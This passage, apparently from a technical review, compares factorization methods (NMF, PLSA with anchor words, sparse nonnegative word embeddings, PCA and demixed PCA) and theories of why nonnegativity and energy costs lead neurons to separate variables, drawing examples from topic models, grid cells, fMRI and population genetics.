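Each atom can be rescaled so that its entries sum to one. At the minimum, each document's codes then sum to its word count. This fixes the first term of the loss, and the second term is minus the log-likelihood that PLSA maximizes. Dividing a document's codes by its word count gives its topic proportions. Stevens, Kegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring Topic Coherence over many models and many topics*, credit this link to a 2008 paper by Chris Ding, Tao Li and Wei Peng. NMF with squared error has the same sign constraints but fits the counts differently.

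So PLSA has the same ambiguity as NMF. In the table above, the topics could be sport and politics, or they could be the two documents themselves, and the likelihood would be the same.

### Anchor words

*Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) chooses between such solutions by assuming that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs with reasonable probability in that topic and almost never in the others. The paper's example is "soccer" for sports. A sports article needn't contain the word, but an article that does is at least partly about sports. This assumption is the separability condition from the face example, applied to the dictionary alone.

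Anchor words make the topics easy to find. In the example, dividing each word's row by its total gives:

- soccer: (⅔, ⅓)
- win: (½, ½)
- senate: (⅓, ⅔)

"Win" lies halfway between the other two words, so it is a mixture, and those two are the anchors. Each anchor word can come from only one topic, so its row is proportional to the amount of that topic in each document. The codes are therefore (2,1) for sports and (1,2) for politics. The row for "win", (3,3), is the sum of these, so each topic uses "win" as often as its own anchor word. This gives the atoms (1,1,0) and (0,1,1).

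With more topics and documents, the rescaled rows fill a shape whose corners are the anchor words' rows. An algorithm can find these corners efficiently by checking which rows are not weighted averages of the others. Without the assumption that every topic has an anchor word, maximizing the likelihood is NP-hard even for two topics, as *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012) notes.

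Real documents are short compared with the vocabulary, so their word counts are very noisy estimates of the underlying probabilities. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply the word-by-document matrix by its own transpose, which records how often words occur together and averages the noise over many documents. They proved that their algorithm recovers the topics in polynomial time if there are enough documents. In the main term of their bound on the number of documents needed, halving an anchor's probability within its topic multiplies that number by 64. The algorithm can't recover the exact mixture of topics in each document, because a short document contains too little information about it.

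Earlier methods with comparable guarantees mostly relied on SVD. They either assumed that each document had one topic or recovered only the subspace that the topics span. Nonnegativity alone would not have identified the topics, since the example has infinitely many nonnegative solutions. The anchor assumption selects one of them, and would select the same one even if the two documents were the true topics.

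Arora and colleagues considered the separability assumption mild because vocabularies contain thousands of words while models typically have 50 to 100 topics. They also cited evidence that topics fitted by existing methods have anchor words, though the topics behind the text may not. Researchers have since proposed weaker conditions, but according to *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023), many anchor-word methods have no obvious extension to cases where separability fails.

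### One newspaper, three factorizations

Topics may be hard to interpret even when the solution is unique. Röder, Both and Hinneburg point out in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures* that topic models give no guarantee that people can interpret their output. Researchers have responded with coherence measures, which score a topic by how strongly its top words are associated with each other.

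Stevens and colleagues used two of these measures to compare SVD, NMF and LDA on 92,600 *New York Times* articles from 2003. They removed very common words and words that occurred fewer than 200 times, and trained models with up to 500 topics. SVD and NMF factored the same transformed counts and both minimized squared error, so the comparison between them is unusually direct, although they differ in orthogonality as well as in sign constraints.

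Both coherence measures add up scores for pairs of a topic's ten highest-weighted words. The UCI measure uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur close together in Wikipedia with how often they would by chance. The UMass measure uses the articles themselves:

score(v, w) = log [(D(v,w) + ε) / D(w)]

D(w) is the number of documents that contain w, and D(v,w) is the number that contain both. The constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when the words never occur together, and its size turned out to affect the ranking. If w occurs in 1,000 documents and never with v, the pair scores −6.9 with the customary ε = 1 but −34.5 with ε = 10⁻¹². The smaller value penalizes topics made of unrelated words much more.

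| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Coherence of all topics, ε = 1 | LDA and NMF about equal, SVD worse |
| Coherence of all topics, ε = 10⁻¹² | LDA best; NMF deteriorates as topics increase; SVD well below both |
| Coherence of the best tenth of topics, ε = 10⁻¹² | NMF on a par with LDA |
| Similarity of 65 word pairs, compared with human ratings | SVD and LDA better than NMF |
| Relatedness of 353 word pairs, compared with human ratings | SVD best |
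| Predicting an article's newspaper section | SVD slightly but significantly best |

NMF's best topics were very coherent. One, with "grilling", "grilled", "spicy", "fried", "pork" and similar words, scored 1.98 on the UCI measure. But after about the first 100 topics, NMF produced many poor ones, including a list with "buzzards", "groundhog", "hoof" and "wheelbarrow" that scored −12.56. One of SVD's better topics combined "stocks", "funds" and "investors" with "weapons", "movie" and "film".

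The coherence test suits SVD badly because a list of the highest-weighted words shows only one of a direction's two ends, and an arbitrary sign determines which one. Stevens and colleagues remark that a high weight has no clear semantic interpretation for SVD. The word-pair tests have a different bias. They measure the angle between word vectors, which does not change when the axes are rotated, so SVD can do well on them even if none of its individual directions means anything.

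This does not explain the classification result. Stevens and colleagues used 57,696 articles from nine sections and trained decision trees, which split the data on one dimension at a time, so the choice of axes matters. SVD still performed slightly better than the other models. In all three models, the most coherent topics were not the ones the trees relied on most. A direction that contrasts two themes may be hard to name but still help tell articles apart.

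### Finding the intruder

Word embeddings apply the same idea to single words. Each word gets a vector, often of 300 numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce dense vectors with both positive and negative entries, and readers can seldom interpret the individual dimensions.

In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell proposed nonnegative sparse embedding (NNSE), which factorizes word co-occurrence data under nonnegativity and sparsity constraints. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues later used a similar objective, with the same sign constraints and penalty on the codes as an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE).

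One argument for the constraints comes from psychology. When people list the properties of something, they name a few that it has and rarely any that it lacks. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that someone might describe Pittsburgh by its erratic weather and large bridges, but not by the absence of the Statue of Liberty. This supports using nonnegative codes as descriptions for people to read, whether or not the original vectors have that structure.

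The usual test of readability is word intrusion, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues devised for topic models in 2009. An experimenter takes the four or five top-ranked words of a dimension and adds an intruder, a word that ranks low on this dimension but high on another. Judges try to pick out the intruder. One item in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) is "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where the intruder is "identity". Random guessing would succeed a fifth of the time with five words and a sixth with six. As with coherence, the judges never see the negative end of a signed dimension.

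Three studies give an idea of the scores:

| Study | Vectors | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | dense, four sources pooled | 57% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | sparse, signed | 71% |
| Luo and colleagues | dense Skip-Gram | 33% |
| Luo and colleagues | nonnegative, simple clipping | 61% |
| Luo and colleagues | nonnegative, adjusted steps | 95% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | dense GloVe / word2vec | 23% / 26% |
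| Subramanian and colleagues | sparse coding of the same vectors | 28% / 42% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | nonnegative sparse autoencoder | 68% / 75% |

Scores from different studies are not comparable. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 dimensions at random from their sparse vectors. This may partly explain why sparse coding scored 71% in one study and 28% or 42% in the other.

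### Separating the sign from the zeros

Faruqui and colleagues showed that codes can become more readable without a sign constraint. They rewrote dense vectors as sparse combinations of atoms, with codes that could take either sign and were more than 90% zeros, and accuracy rose by 14 points. The new vectors were ten to twenty times longer, so the gain could come from their length as well as their sparsity.

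In *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015) imposed nonnegativity without a sparsity penalty on Skip-Gram, the version of word2vec that trains a word's vector to predict its neighbours. Their simple variant sets any entry that an update would make negative to zero. The other variant first shrinks the step size to limit how many entries would cross zero at once. Both enforce the same sign constraint, yet their scores differ by 33 points, more than the difference between the simple variant and ordinary Skip-Gram. Luo and colleagues also changed the learning rates and put words and their contexts in one shared space, so even the simple variant's gain over ordinary Skip-Gram may not be due to the sign constraint alone.

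The nonnegativity constraint probably made Luo and colleagues' word vectors sparse too, though they did not report how many entries were zero. Skip-Gram raises the dot product between a word and its neighbours, and lowers it between the word and randomly drawn words. The dot product of two nonnegative vectors can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the vectors have no active dimension in common. Training therefore pushes unrelated words onto separate dimensions, and clipping negative values to zero leaves many entries exactly zero.

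The autoencoder of Subramanian and colleagues combines a sign constraint with penalties that strongly favour zeros. It turns each 300-dimensional vector into 1,000 codes between 0 and 1. One penalty keeps the average activity of each dimension low, and another pushes codes away from intermediate values. They describe the sparse-coding baseline as nonnegative too. If it was, the sign constraint cannot explain why the autoencoder scored 33 to 40 points higher. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, because they chose its settings using an automatic measure of coherence but kept the baseline's original settings, which had been tuned for word similarity.

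Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, come closest to holding sparsity fixed. They compared three sparse methods with 300 dimensions each, and only NNSE required nonnegative codes. They measured how much the intruder stood out with a ratio rather than with judges: the average distance between the intruder and the top words, divided by the average distance among the top words.

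| Method | Sign constraint | Share of zeros | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense vectors (three methods) | no | 0% | 1.07 to 1.12 |
| Sparse coding of word2vec vectors | no | 88% | 1.24 |
| Word2vec trained with a sparsity penalty | no | 90% | 1.39 |
| NNSE | yes | 89% | 1.55 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that nonnegativity might help beyond the effect of sparsity. The result is consistent with this, but NNSE also used different data, a table of co-occurrence statistics for 40,000 words, and optimized a different objective. The two methods without a sign constraint differ from each other by 0.15, almost as much as the better one differs from NNSE, so changes unrelated to sign can produce a gap of about this size.

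A clean test of nonnegativity would learn signed and nonnegative codes of equal width from the same word vectors, adjust the penalties until both had the same share of zeros, and show both to the same judges. No published study appears to have done this. Faruqui and colleagues computed signed and nonnegative codes of the same width from the same vectors, but they rounded every nonzero value in the nonnegative codes to 1 and ran the intrusion test only on the signed codes. Balogh and colleagues investigated whether sparsity and nonnegativity make embeddings interpretable, but they used only nonnegative codes because Murphy and colleagues had reported a benefit, so their study can't measure that benefit.

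Codes with negative entries can be readable if the atoms have names. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) uses the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as atoms, along with 11 directions for grammatical properties. In a randomly chosen example, "carbon" is 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.3 of "fossil", 0.13 of "wood" and smaller amounts of other words, minus 0.14 of "past tense" and 0.078 of "plural noun". The vectors are centred on their mean, so a negative amount of "past tense" means less of it than in the average word.

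In this example all the ordinary words have positive coefficients, although the method allowed negative ones. The negative coefficients all belong to grammatical directions, which Templeton computed by projection instead of sparse coding. The coefficient for "noun" is −0.21, even though the word is a noun. Templeton had made the grammatical directions orthogonal to each other, which may have changed what this one measures, so that its label no longer fits.

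### What readable dimensions cost

In these studies, vectors that were both sparse and nonnegative were always easier to read than dense ones, but the size of the gain varied. For Subramanian and colleagues, it was 45 to 49 points with the autoencoder but only 5 with sparse coding of GloVe vectors, if that baseline was indeed nonnegative. How much performance the more readable vectors lose depends on the task, and often they lose none. The binary codes of Faruqui and colleagues beat the original dense vectors by an average of 4.8 points over seven tests, most of them text classification, and their signed sparse codes beat them by 4.2. The better variant of Luo and colleagues beat ordinary Skip-Gram on each of three word similarity tests.

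The results of Subramanian and colleagues' autoencoder depend on which word vectors it started from. With GloVe, it raised scores on six of seven tests, including question classification, which rose from 82.8% to 88.2%. With word2vec, it raised three scores and lowered four. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell in both cases. Expanding the code to 2,000 dimensions or more made the dimensions easier to read but severely reduced performance on other tasks. In the extreme case of one dimension per word, the code would be perfectly readable but would contain no information about how words relate.

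Performance drops most on analogies. In the standard test, programs add and subtract word vectors to find, for example, the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man". In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, NNSE got 29% correct, while dense word2vec vectors got 74%. But sparse coding without a sign constraint also got 29% with 300 dimensions, and 67% with 3,000. The loss at the smaller size can therefore occur without nonnegativity, and a wider dictionary can recover most of it.

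Templeton's signed codes had the same weakness. With about 127 nonzero entries per word, they raised accuracy on classifying film reviews from 85.4% to 87.5%, but accuracy on analogies fell from 88% to 50%. Converting the codes back into dense vectors raised analogy accuracy to 83%, so the codes had kept most of the information, but comparing them directly made it harder to use.

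## Nonnegative firing rates and neurons that code one variable

Researchers who build word vectors can choose whether to allow negative codes, but a neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical pulses it sends per second, cannot fall below zero. Some neurons respond to a single variable that a person can name. Grid cells, for example, track an animal's position by firing at places that form a hexagonal lattice, and object-vector cells fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object. Other neurons respond to mixtures of variables. James Whittington, William Dorrell and others developed a theory in which nonnegativity and the energy used in firing together determine whether neurons separate variables or mix them.

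### Why rotating the code costs energy

Let the vector z hold the firing rates of a population of neurons, and suppose other neurons read information from the population as Wz, where W is a weight matrix. In factorization terms, the firing rates are the codes and the columns of W are the atoms. Only the codes have to be nonnegative, so this is a form of semi-NMF.

For any rotation matrix O:

Wz = (WOᵀ)(Oz)

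The rotated population Oz, read out with rotated weights, carries the same information as z. This is a special case of the freedom to insert an invertible matrix Q between the two factors. A penalty on squared firing rates and squared weights rules out most choices of Q, because stretching the codes or the atoms changes the penalty. But rotations preserve length, so they leave the penalty unchanged. If firing rates could be negative, neurons that each code one variable would therefore have no advantage over neurons that code mixtures.

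In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) use two neurons to explain how nonnegativity makes mixing variables increase total activity. Suppose two independent variables, e₁ and e₂, are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron codes one variable, each needs a baseline of 1 to stay nonnegative. A rotation turns their signals into 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. Both can fall to −1.4, so each neuron now needs a baseline of 1.4. Before adding baselines, the average squared activity of the two neurons adds up to 0.67 for both codes. With baselines, it is 2.67 for the separate code and 4.59 for the mixed one.

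Their first theorem generalizes this to any number of neurons and independent variables. If each variable has variance σ² and ranges from −a to a, the lowest possible energy of a linear code is:

energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

Here Mⱼₖ is how strongly neuron j responds to variable k, and the sum runs over all neurons and all pairs of different variables. C is the total variance of the firing rates, which the theorem holds fixed so that the population can't save energy by not firing. The sum is zero only if no neuron responds to more than one variable.

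A second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the variables and must be able to reproduce those mixtures. The most efficient code still separates the variables if they enter the mixtures along orthogonal directions of equal length and the total size of the readout weights is fixed. A few random directions in a high-dimensional space nearly meet the first condition.

The published version of this second theorem was wrong because it left out the assumption that each firing rate is a linear function of the variables plus a constant. The corrected version includes a counterexample with four neurons. Two mixtures of the variables are each represented by two neurons, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, similar to the ON and OFF cells of the retina. These neurons need no baseline, and their energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with equally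 large readout weights. Rotating the mixtures before splitting them does not change the energy. Nonnegativity therefore makes rotations increase the energy when one neuron has to carry both the positive and the negative values of a signal, but not when a pair of neurons can share them.

### Networks with and without the constraint

Whittington and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to turn one linear mixture of six independent variables into another. They scored each hidden unit by the fraction of its information that concerned the variable it encoded most strongly. With nonnegativity and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units specialized in single variables. Removing any one of these constraints led to units that mixed variables, so nonnegativity was necessary but not sufficient.

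The effect also appeared in nonlinear networks, which the theorems do not cover. In networks with five hidden layers and distorted inputs, the early layers mixed the variables and the later ones separated them. In a model of a rodent that tracks both its position and nearby objects, units with a ReLU split into grid-like cells and object-vector-like cells, while units without a ReLU formed a single group with no clear pattern.

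A ReLU also produces zeros, so sparsity might explain these results. To check, Whittington and colleagues trained networks with penalties of several strengths on the sum of absolute activities, but the penalties did not separate the variables. They concluded that the effect of ReLUs comes from nonnegativity, not sparsity.

That conclusion depends on the variables they used. For two variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sum of absolute activities averages 1 in a signed code that keeps them separate and 0.94 after a rotation by 45 degrees, so the penalty is lower when they are mixed. But if each variable is zero 90% of the time and otherwise 1 or −1, the averages are 0.20 for the separate code and 0.27 for the rotated one, so the penalty is lower when they are separate. In another of their experiments, the data consisted of six categories, only one of which was present at a time, and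 the sparsity penalty separated them too, which fits this explanation. Nonnegativity can therefore separate variables that are rarely zero, which a sparsity penalty fails to separate, but a sparsity penalty may be enough for variables that are usually zero.

### Range instead of independence

The proof of the first theorem uses independence mainly to establish that the lowest value of a sum is the sum of the lowest values. This only requires that the variables reach their extremes at the same time in some of the data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a more general theory on this observation in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*.

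For example, two uncorrelated variables might have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. Two neurons that each code one variable need baselines of 1, which add 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. A single neuron that codes the sum needs a baseline of 2 if both variables are sometimes −1 at once, which adds 2² = 4. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, the baseline adds only 1.2² = 1.44, so mixing the variables uses less energy than coding them separately.

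Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact condition for linear autoencoders that reconstruct the variables perfectly. Plot each data point by the values of its variables, with their means subtracted, and draw the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Then construct a matrix F whose diagonal entries are the squared lowest values of the variables and whose other entries are minus their covariances. (If a variable extends further below its mean than above it, its sign is flipped first.) The optimal code separates all the variables if and only if the hull contains every point y with:

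yᵀF⁻¹y = 1

These points usually form an ellipse. For the two uncorrelated variables above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 that touches all four sides of the square from −1 to 1. Leaving the corners of the square out of the data doesn't change the code, as long as the missing parts do not reach the circle.

In one test, removing a single data point changed the optimal code from separate to mixed. A rare point can have this effect because the theory requires perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very improbable points.

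They also trained nonlinear networks on images with one bright pixel. The networks had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in the region it was. When these two variables were independent, the hidden units separated them only if nonnegativity and the energy costs were both imposed. Removing combinations at the corners of the variables' range caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left the corners intact, even when both changes made the variables equally dependent.

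The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder that was trained on more realistic images and whose latents could take only certain discrete values. Here the discrete values, rather than nonnegativity, made the individual axes matter, so a sign constraint is not the only way to break the rotation symmetry.

The theory may also explain two conflicting experiments on grid cells. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that the cells' firing patterns shifted towards rewarded places, mixing position with reward. William Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the patterns but left them purely spatial. Boccara's group kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day, which made some combinations of position and reward impossible. Butler's group alternated between fixed and random rewards, so position and reward were correlated but every combination could occur. In simulations by Dorrell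 and colleagues, the code kept position and reward separate until every room had fixed rewards. This fits both experiments, but the explanation came after the results.

Neurons can also appear mixed because the analysis leaves out a variable. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron coded only one object. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to respond to a mixture of the other two.

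### Recovering variables from mixtures

In data from a real network or brain, the directions of different variables may overlap. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extended the theory to this case. They assume that the data have the form x = As, where s contains the source variables and the columns of A are linearly independent atoms. A nonnegative affine autoencoder then solves this problem:

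minimize ⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

subject to z = W_in x + b_in, x = W_out z + b_out and z ≥ 0

The angle brackets denote an average over the data, and "affine" means linear plus a constant. The method is a version of semi-NMF with energy penalties, a constant offset and codes that must be affine functions of the data. It has no sparsity penalty.

The method recovers the sources if every source has at least one neuron and no neuron depends on more than one source. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington proved that this happens if and only if the sources are "tightly scattered". As before, the condition compares the convex hull of the centred sources with an ellipse, but the matrix that defines the ellipse now also depends on the atoms:

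F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the sources, and D is a diagonal matrix that makes the diagonal entries of F equal to the squared lowest values of the sources. The ellipse therefore still touches the sides of a box set by those values, but overlap between the atoms tilts it. Tight scattering has two parts:

- The convex hull of the sources contains the ellipse.
- The hull and the ellipse touch only where the ellipse reaches furthest along one of the source axes.

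The tilt can push the ellipse out through a missing corner, so that the method mixes the sources, or turn the ellipse away from such a corner, so that the method recovers sources it would otherwise have mixed.

The proof works with the dot products between the population's responses to different inputs. The problem is convex in these dot products, so a code that no small change can improve is the best one. It is therefore enough to check whether adding a slightly mixed neuron would lower the objective. This reformulation does not provide a fast algorithm, because even checking whether a table of dot products could come from nonnegative codes is NP-hard.

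Earlier conditions for NMF and related methods were either necessary or sufficient, but not both. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington describe theirs as the first necessary and sufficient condition for semi-NMF. But it applies only to this objective, whose energy penalties select among the many possible semi-NMF solutions. Like the minimum-volume theorems, it does not cover SAEs with more atoms than dimensions.

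The condition is also necessary, so the method fails whenever it is violated. Suppose two independent variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and their atoms have length one and a cosine of ρ between them. The off-diagonal entry of F is ρ(4/3 + 2λ/(1 − ρ²)). If this entry exceeds 1, the ellipse becomes a hyperbola, which extends to infinity, so no finite set of data can enclose it. This happens when the cosine exceeds 0.75 for very small λ, or about 0.28 for λ = 1. The optimal code then mixes the variables because their atoms point in similar directions, even though the variables are independent and every combination of their values occurs.

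### When single neurons are unique

A related question is whether every optimal network for a task must contain the same neurons. In many problems with nonnegativity constraints and energy costs, all optimal populations have the same dot products between population responses. They can therefore differ only by rotations or reflections that keep every firing rate nonnegative.

Suppose two neurons have the rates (1,0) in one situation and (0,1) in another. Any rotation by less than 90 degrees makes one of the rates negative. But if the rates are (2,1) and (1,2), one can rotate them by up to about 27 degrees in either direction without making any rate negative, so nonnegativity no longer determines the individual neurons uniquely.

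A second theorem by Dorrell, Latham and Whittington gives a general condition, again based on an ellipse, this time centred on the average firing rates. The diagonal entries of the ellipse's matrix F are the squares of those averages, and the other entries can take any values that keep F positive definite. If the convex hull of the firing rates contains at least one such ellipse, and the two touch only in the axis directions, then every optimal population consists of the same neurons in some order.

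The proof is short. Let m be the vector of average rates and o a row of the rotation matrix. For the new neuron to stay nonnegative everywhere on the ellipse, the following must hold:

(o·m)² ≥ oᵀFo

Both sides add up to the squared length of m over all rows, so each inequality must be an equality. The condition on where the hull and the ellipse touch then implies that every row selects a single original neuron. This theorem gives only a sufficient condition, but Dorrell, Latham and Whittington conjecture that the condition is also necessary.

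They applied the result to grid cells, which come in groups called modules. Cells in one module share a lattice, shifted to different positions, and the lattice spacing differs between modules. When they tested pairs of idealized cells from two modules, the cells were unique unless the frequency of one lattice was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's.

Two cosine waves illustrate the problem with whole-number frequency ratios. When cos(2x) is at its minimum of −1, cos(x) is zero, so the two never reach their minimum together. That corner of their joint range is empty, which leaves room for a rotation. If the frequency ratio is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. Other theories predict that modules should avoid whole-number ratios to encode space efficiently, which would explain why each module has its own neurons.

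### Classifying brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen rather than firing rates, and these changes can be positive or negative. NMF therefore may not suit fMRI data, even if firing rates are nonnegative.

Xie, Douglas and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks*, compared eight algorithms on 304 scans from 51 people: two versions of NMF, four of ICA and two of sparse coding. Each algorithm factorized a scan into spatial maps, or "networks", and a time course for each map. A classifier then used the time courses to predict whether the person was watching a video, listening to audio or resting. One sparse method, K-SVD, let each location in the brain contribute to at most eight networks. The other penalized the sum of absolute values in the maps. Both sparse methods allowed negative values.

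The table shows average accuracy with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Xie and colleagues give 50% as chance accuracy.

| Method | 20 networks | 50 networks | 20 networks, cleaned scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, alternating least squares | 63% | 60% | 58% |
| NMF, projected gradient | 63% | 66% | 58% |
| ICA, four versions | 64–67% | 59–73% | 67–70% |
| K-SVD | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Sparse coding with a penalty | 74% | 75% | 74% |

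The abstract reports that NMF was the least accurate and that sparse coding with a penalty consistently outperformed ICA, but neither result held in every test. With 50 networks, a version of ICA scored lowest. With 50 networks and random forests, another type of classifier, sparse coding with a penalty scored 69%, while three versions of ICA scored between 72% and 75%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that NMF did poorly because it discarded negative signals that carried information about the task. For instance, one brain network is less active during tasks than at rest, and NMF may have been unable to use it to recognize rest. But the NMF maps also looked like anatomical images, with brightness that depended on the type of tissue. This is probably because NMF cannot subtract an average brain image first, as ICA does, since some values would become negative. The average then has to be spread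 across the atoms, as the torso was in the stick figures. The affine autoencoder avoids this problem with its constant offset.

Sparser maps gave more accurate results within each algorithm, but sparsity had no significant effect once Xie and colleagues accounted for how strongly the maps covered different types of tissue and the fluid around the brain. Signal in the fluid, which indicates noise, predicted lower accuracy. Xie and colleagues concede that sparse maps may do better simply because they leave out noisy regions.

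The same adjustment moved the projected-gradient version of NMF from 5 points below the best version of ICA to 7 points above it. The 5-point gap may be unreliable, because the average accuracies for the same scans put that version 12 points below ICA before any adjustment. The study also can't isolate the effect of the sign constraint, because none of its methods combined nonnegativity with an explicit sparsity constraint.

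## PCA and SVD on brain recordings and language models

PCA allows both positive and negative values, so it can represent the decreases that NMF could not in the brain scans Xie and colleagues analysed. Neuroscientists often start with PCA when they analyse recordings from many neurons, and language model researchers have used it as a baseline for newer methods.

### What PCA guarantees

With k atoms, no method can achieve a smaller squared error than SVD with its k leading directions, whatever sign constraints it uses, because the product of a k-atom dictionary and any codes has rank at most k. NMF can therefore equal SVD at best. This limit applies to the total number of atoms, not the number used for each input. An SAE with 2,000 atoms that uses 20 for each input may reconstruct the data better than 20 principal components, because it can choose a different 20 each time.

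If the singular values are all different, the SVD is unique except for signs, and standard algorithms find it quickly without a random start. The components are nested, so computing a seventh leaves the first six unchanged, whereas an NMF with seven atoms may look quite different from one with six.

PCA uses only the covariances between units, which leave out much of the data's structure. Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* with three sets of points that have the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur. Two datasets can also have the same covariances but differ in whether their codes are sparse or nonnegative, so PCA can't take advantage of these properties.

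### Independent causes, mixed components

Suppose two independent causes of equal variance act along atoms a and b, which have length one and a dot product of c. The covariance matrix is aaᵀ + bbᵀ, and multiplying it by the sum and the difference of the atoms gives:

(aaᵀ + bbᵀ)(a + b) = (1 + c)(a + b)

(aaᵀ + bbᵀ)(a − b) = (1 − c)(a − b)

So the principal components are the sum and the difference, and neither is one of the causes. With c = 0.6, the sum accounts for 80% of the variance. If one cause is stronger, the first component tilts towards it but still contains some of the other. PCA separates two uncorrelated causes only if their atoms are orthogonal and their variances differ. Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they use PCA to find links between distant regions. According to *δ-MAPS*, which proposes a different method for such data, orthogonality makes it hard to identify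 the distinct modes of variability and separate their effects.

In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) analyzed recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. Six principal components explained 69% of the variance in the average firing rates, but a single component could mix information about the first vibration with information about the decision.

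Their alternative, demixed PCA, uses the experimenter's labels. It splits the data X into parts that depend on time alone, on the stimulus, on the decision, or on both together. For each part X_φ, it then fits one matrix D_φ to read a few components from the full data and another, F_φ, to reconstruct that part:

minimize ‖X_φ − F_φD_φX‖²

Axes for different parts do not have to be orthogonal. The resulting components explained almost as much variance as ordinary PCA and separated stimulus from decision almost perfectly. These data could therefore be described compactly without PCA's mixed components.

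Orthogonality only partly explains why PCA mixed the variables. Across four datasets, Kobak and colleagues compared 277 pairs of axes for different parts of the data and found that 38, or 14%, were significantly non-orthogonal. An older version of their method that required orthogonal axes separated the variables less well and found no decision components in one of the tasks, though it also differed in other ways. But most of the axes were close to orthogonal, so there must have been other reasons. One is that between 65% and 90% of the signal variance consisted of changes over the course of a trial that were the same in every condition. PCA ranks directions by how much variance they capture, whether or not that variance relates to the variables being studied.

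### Waves in data that do not oscillate

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA can return wave-like components from data that contain no oscillation. Smoothness in time or space is enough to produce them, as are slight differences in when a signal occurs across observations.

Four measurements in a row are enough to see the effect of smoothness. Suppose each has mean zero and variance one, and the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between measurements two steps apart and 0.125 between the first and the last. A signal like this gradually loses its memory of the past and has no rhythm. Its principal components are:

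| Component | Share of variance | Sign changes | Cosine wave for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.78, 1, 1, 0.78) | 52% | 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (2, 1, −1, −2) | 25% | 1 | (2.4, 1, −1, −2.4) |
| (1, −0.78, −0.78, 1) | 13% | 2 | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| (1, −2, 2, −1) | 9% | 3 | (1, −2.4, 2.4, −1) |

Neighbouring measurements tend to rise and fall together, so the first component, the direction of greatest variance, gives them all the same sign. The next component must be orthogonal to the first, so it needs both positive and negative entries. It captures the most variance by changing sign only once, since most neighbours then still share a sign. Each later component has to change sign more often and captures less variance.

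These waves require free signs, but free signs and orthogonality don't fully explain them. Rotating the first two components by 45 degrees gives (0.75, 0.62, 0.17, −0.14) and its mirror image, which could be called "early" and "late". These are also orthogonal and span the same plane, so they reconstruct the data equally well. PCA produces the waves instead because it puts as much variance as possible into the first component, which in this example turns "early" and "late" into an average and a contrast.

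As Shinn pointed out, ordinary cross-validation does not detect the problem. Held-out data are as smooth as the training data, so they produce the same waves.

### Maps of human genes

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began using PCA in the 1970s to map genetic variation across continents. They interpreted the gradients and waves in their maps as traces of particular migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008) argued that these patterns resembled the waves that PCA generally produces from spatial data.

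The mathematics is the same as in the four-measurement example. Novembre and Stephens explain in their supplement that the components are approximately cosines if populations are evenly spaced along a line and their covariance falls by a constant factor with each step. On a two-dimensional grid, the first two components are usually gradients at right angles, followed by a saddle and a mound.

They also simulated a square habitat in which neighbouring populations exchanged migrants at the same constant rate everywhere. The simulation had no special migrations, but all ten runs produced the two gradients, and usually the saddle and the mound. The direction of the first gradient varied, though about 10 of the 45 pairs of runs had roughly the same first two maps. Two researchers who obtained matching maps from separate genetic data could easily have taken the match as confirmation of a shared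 history.

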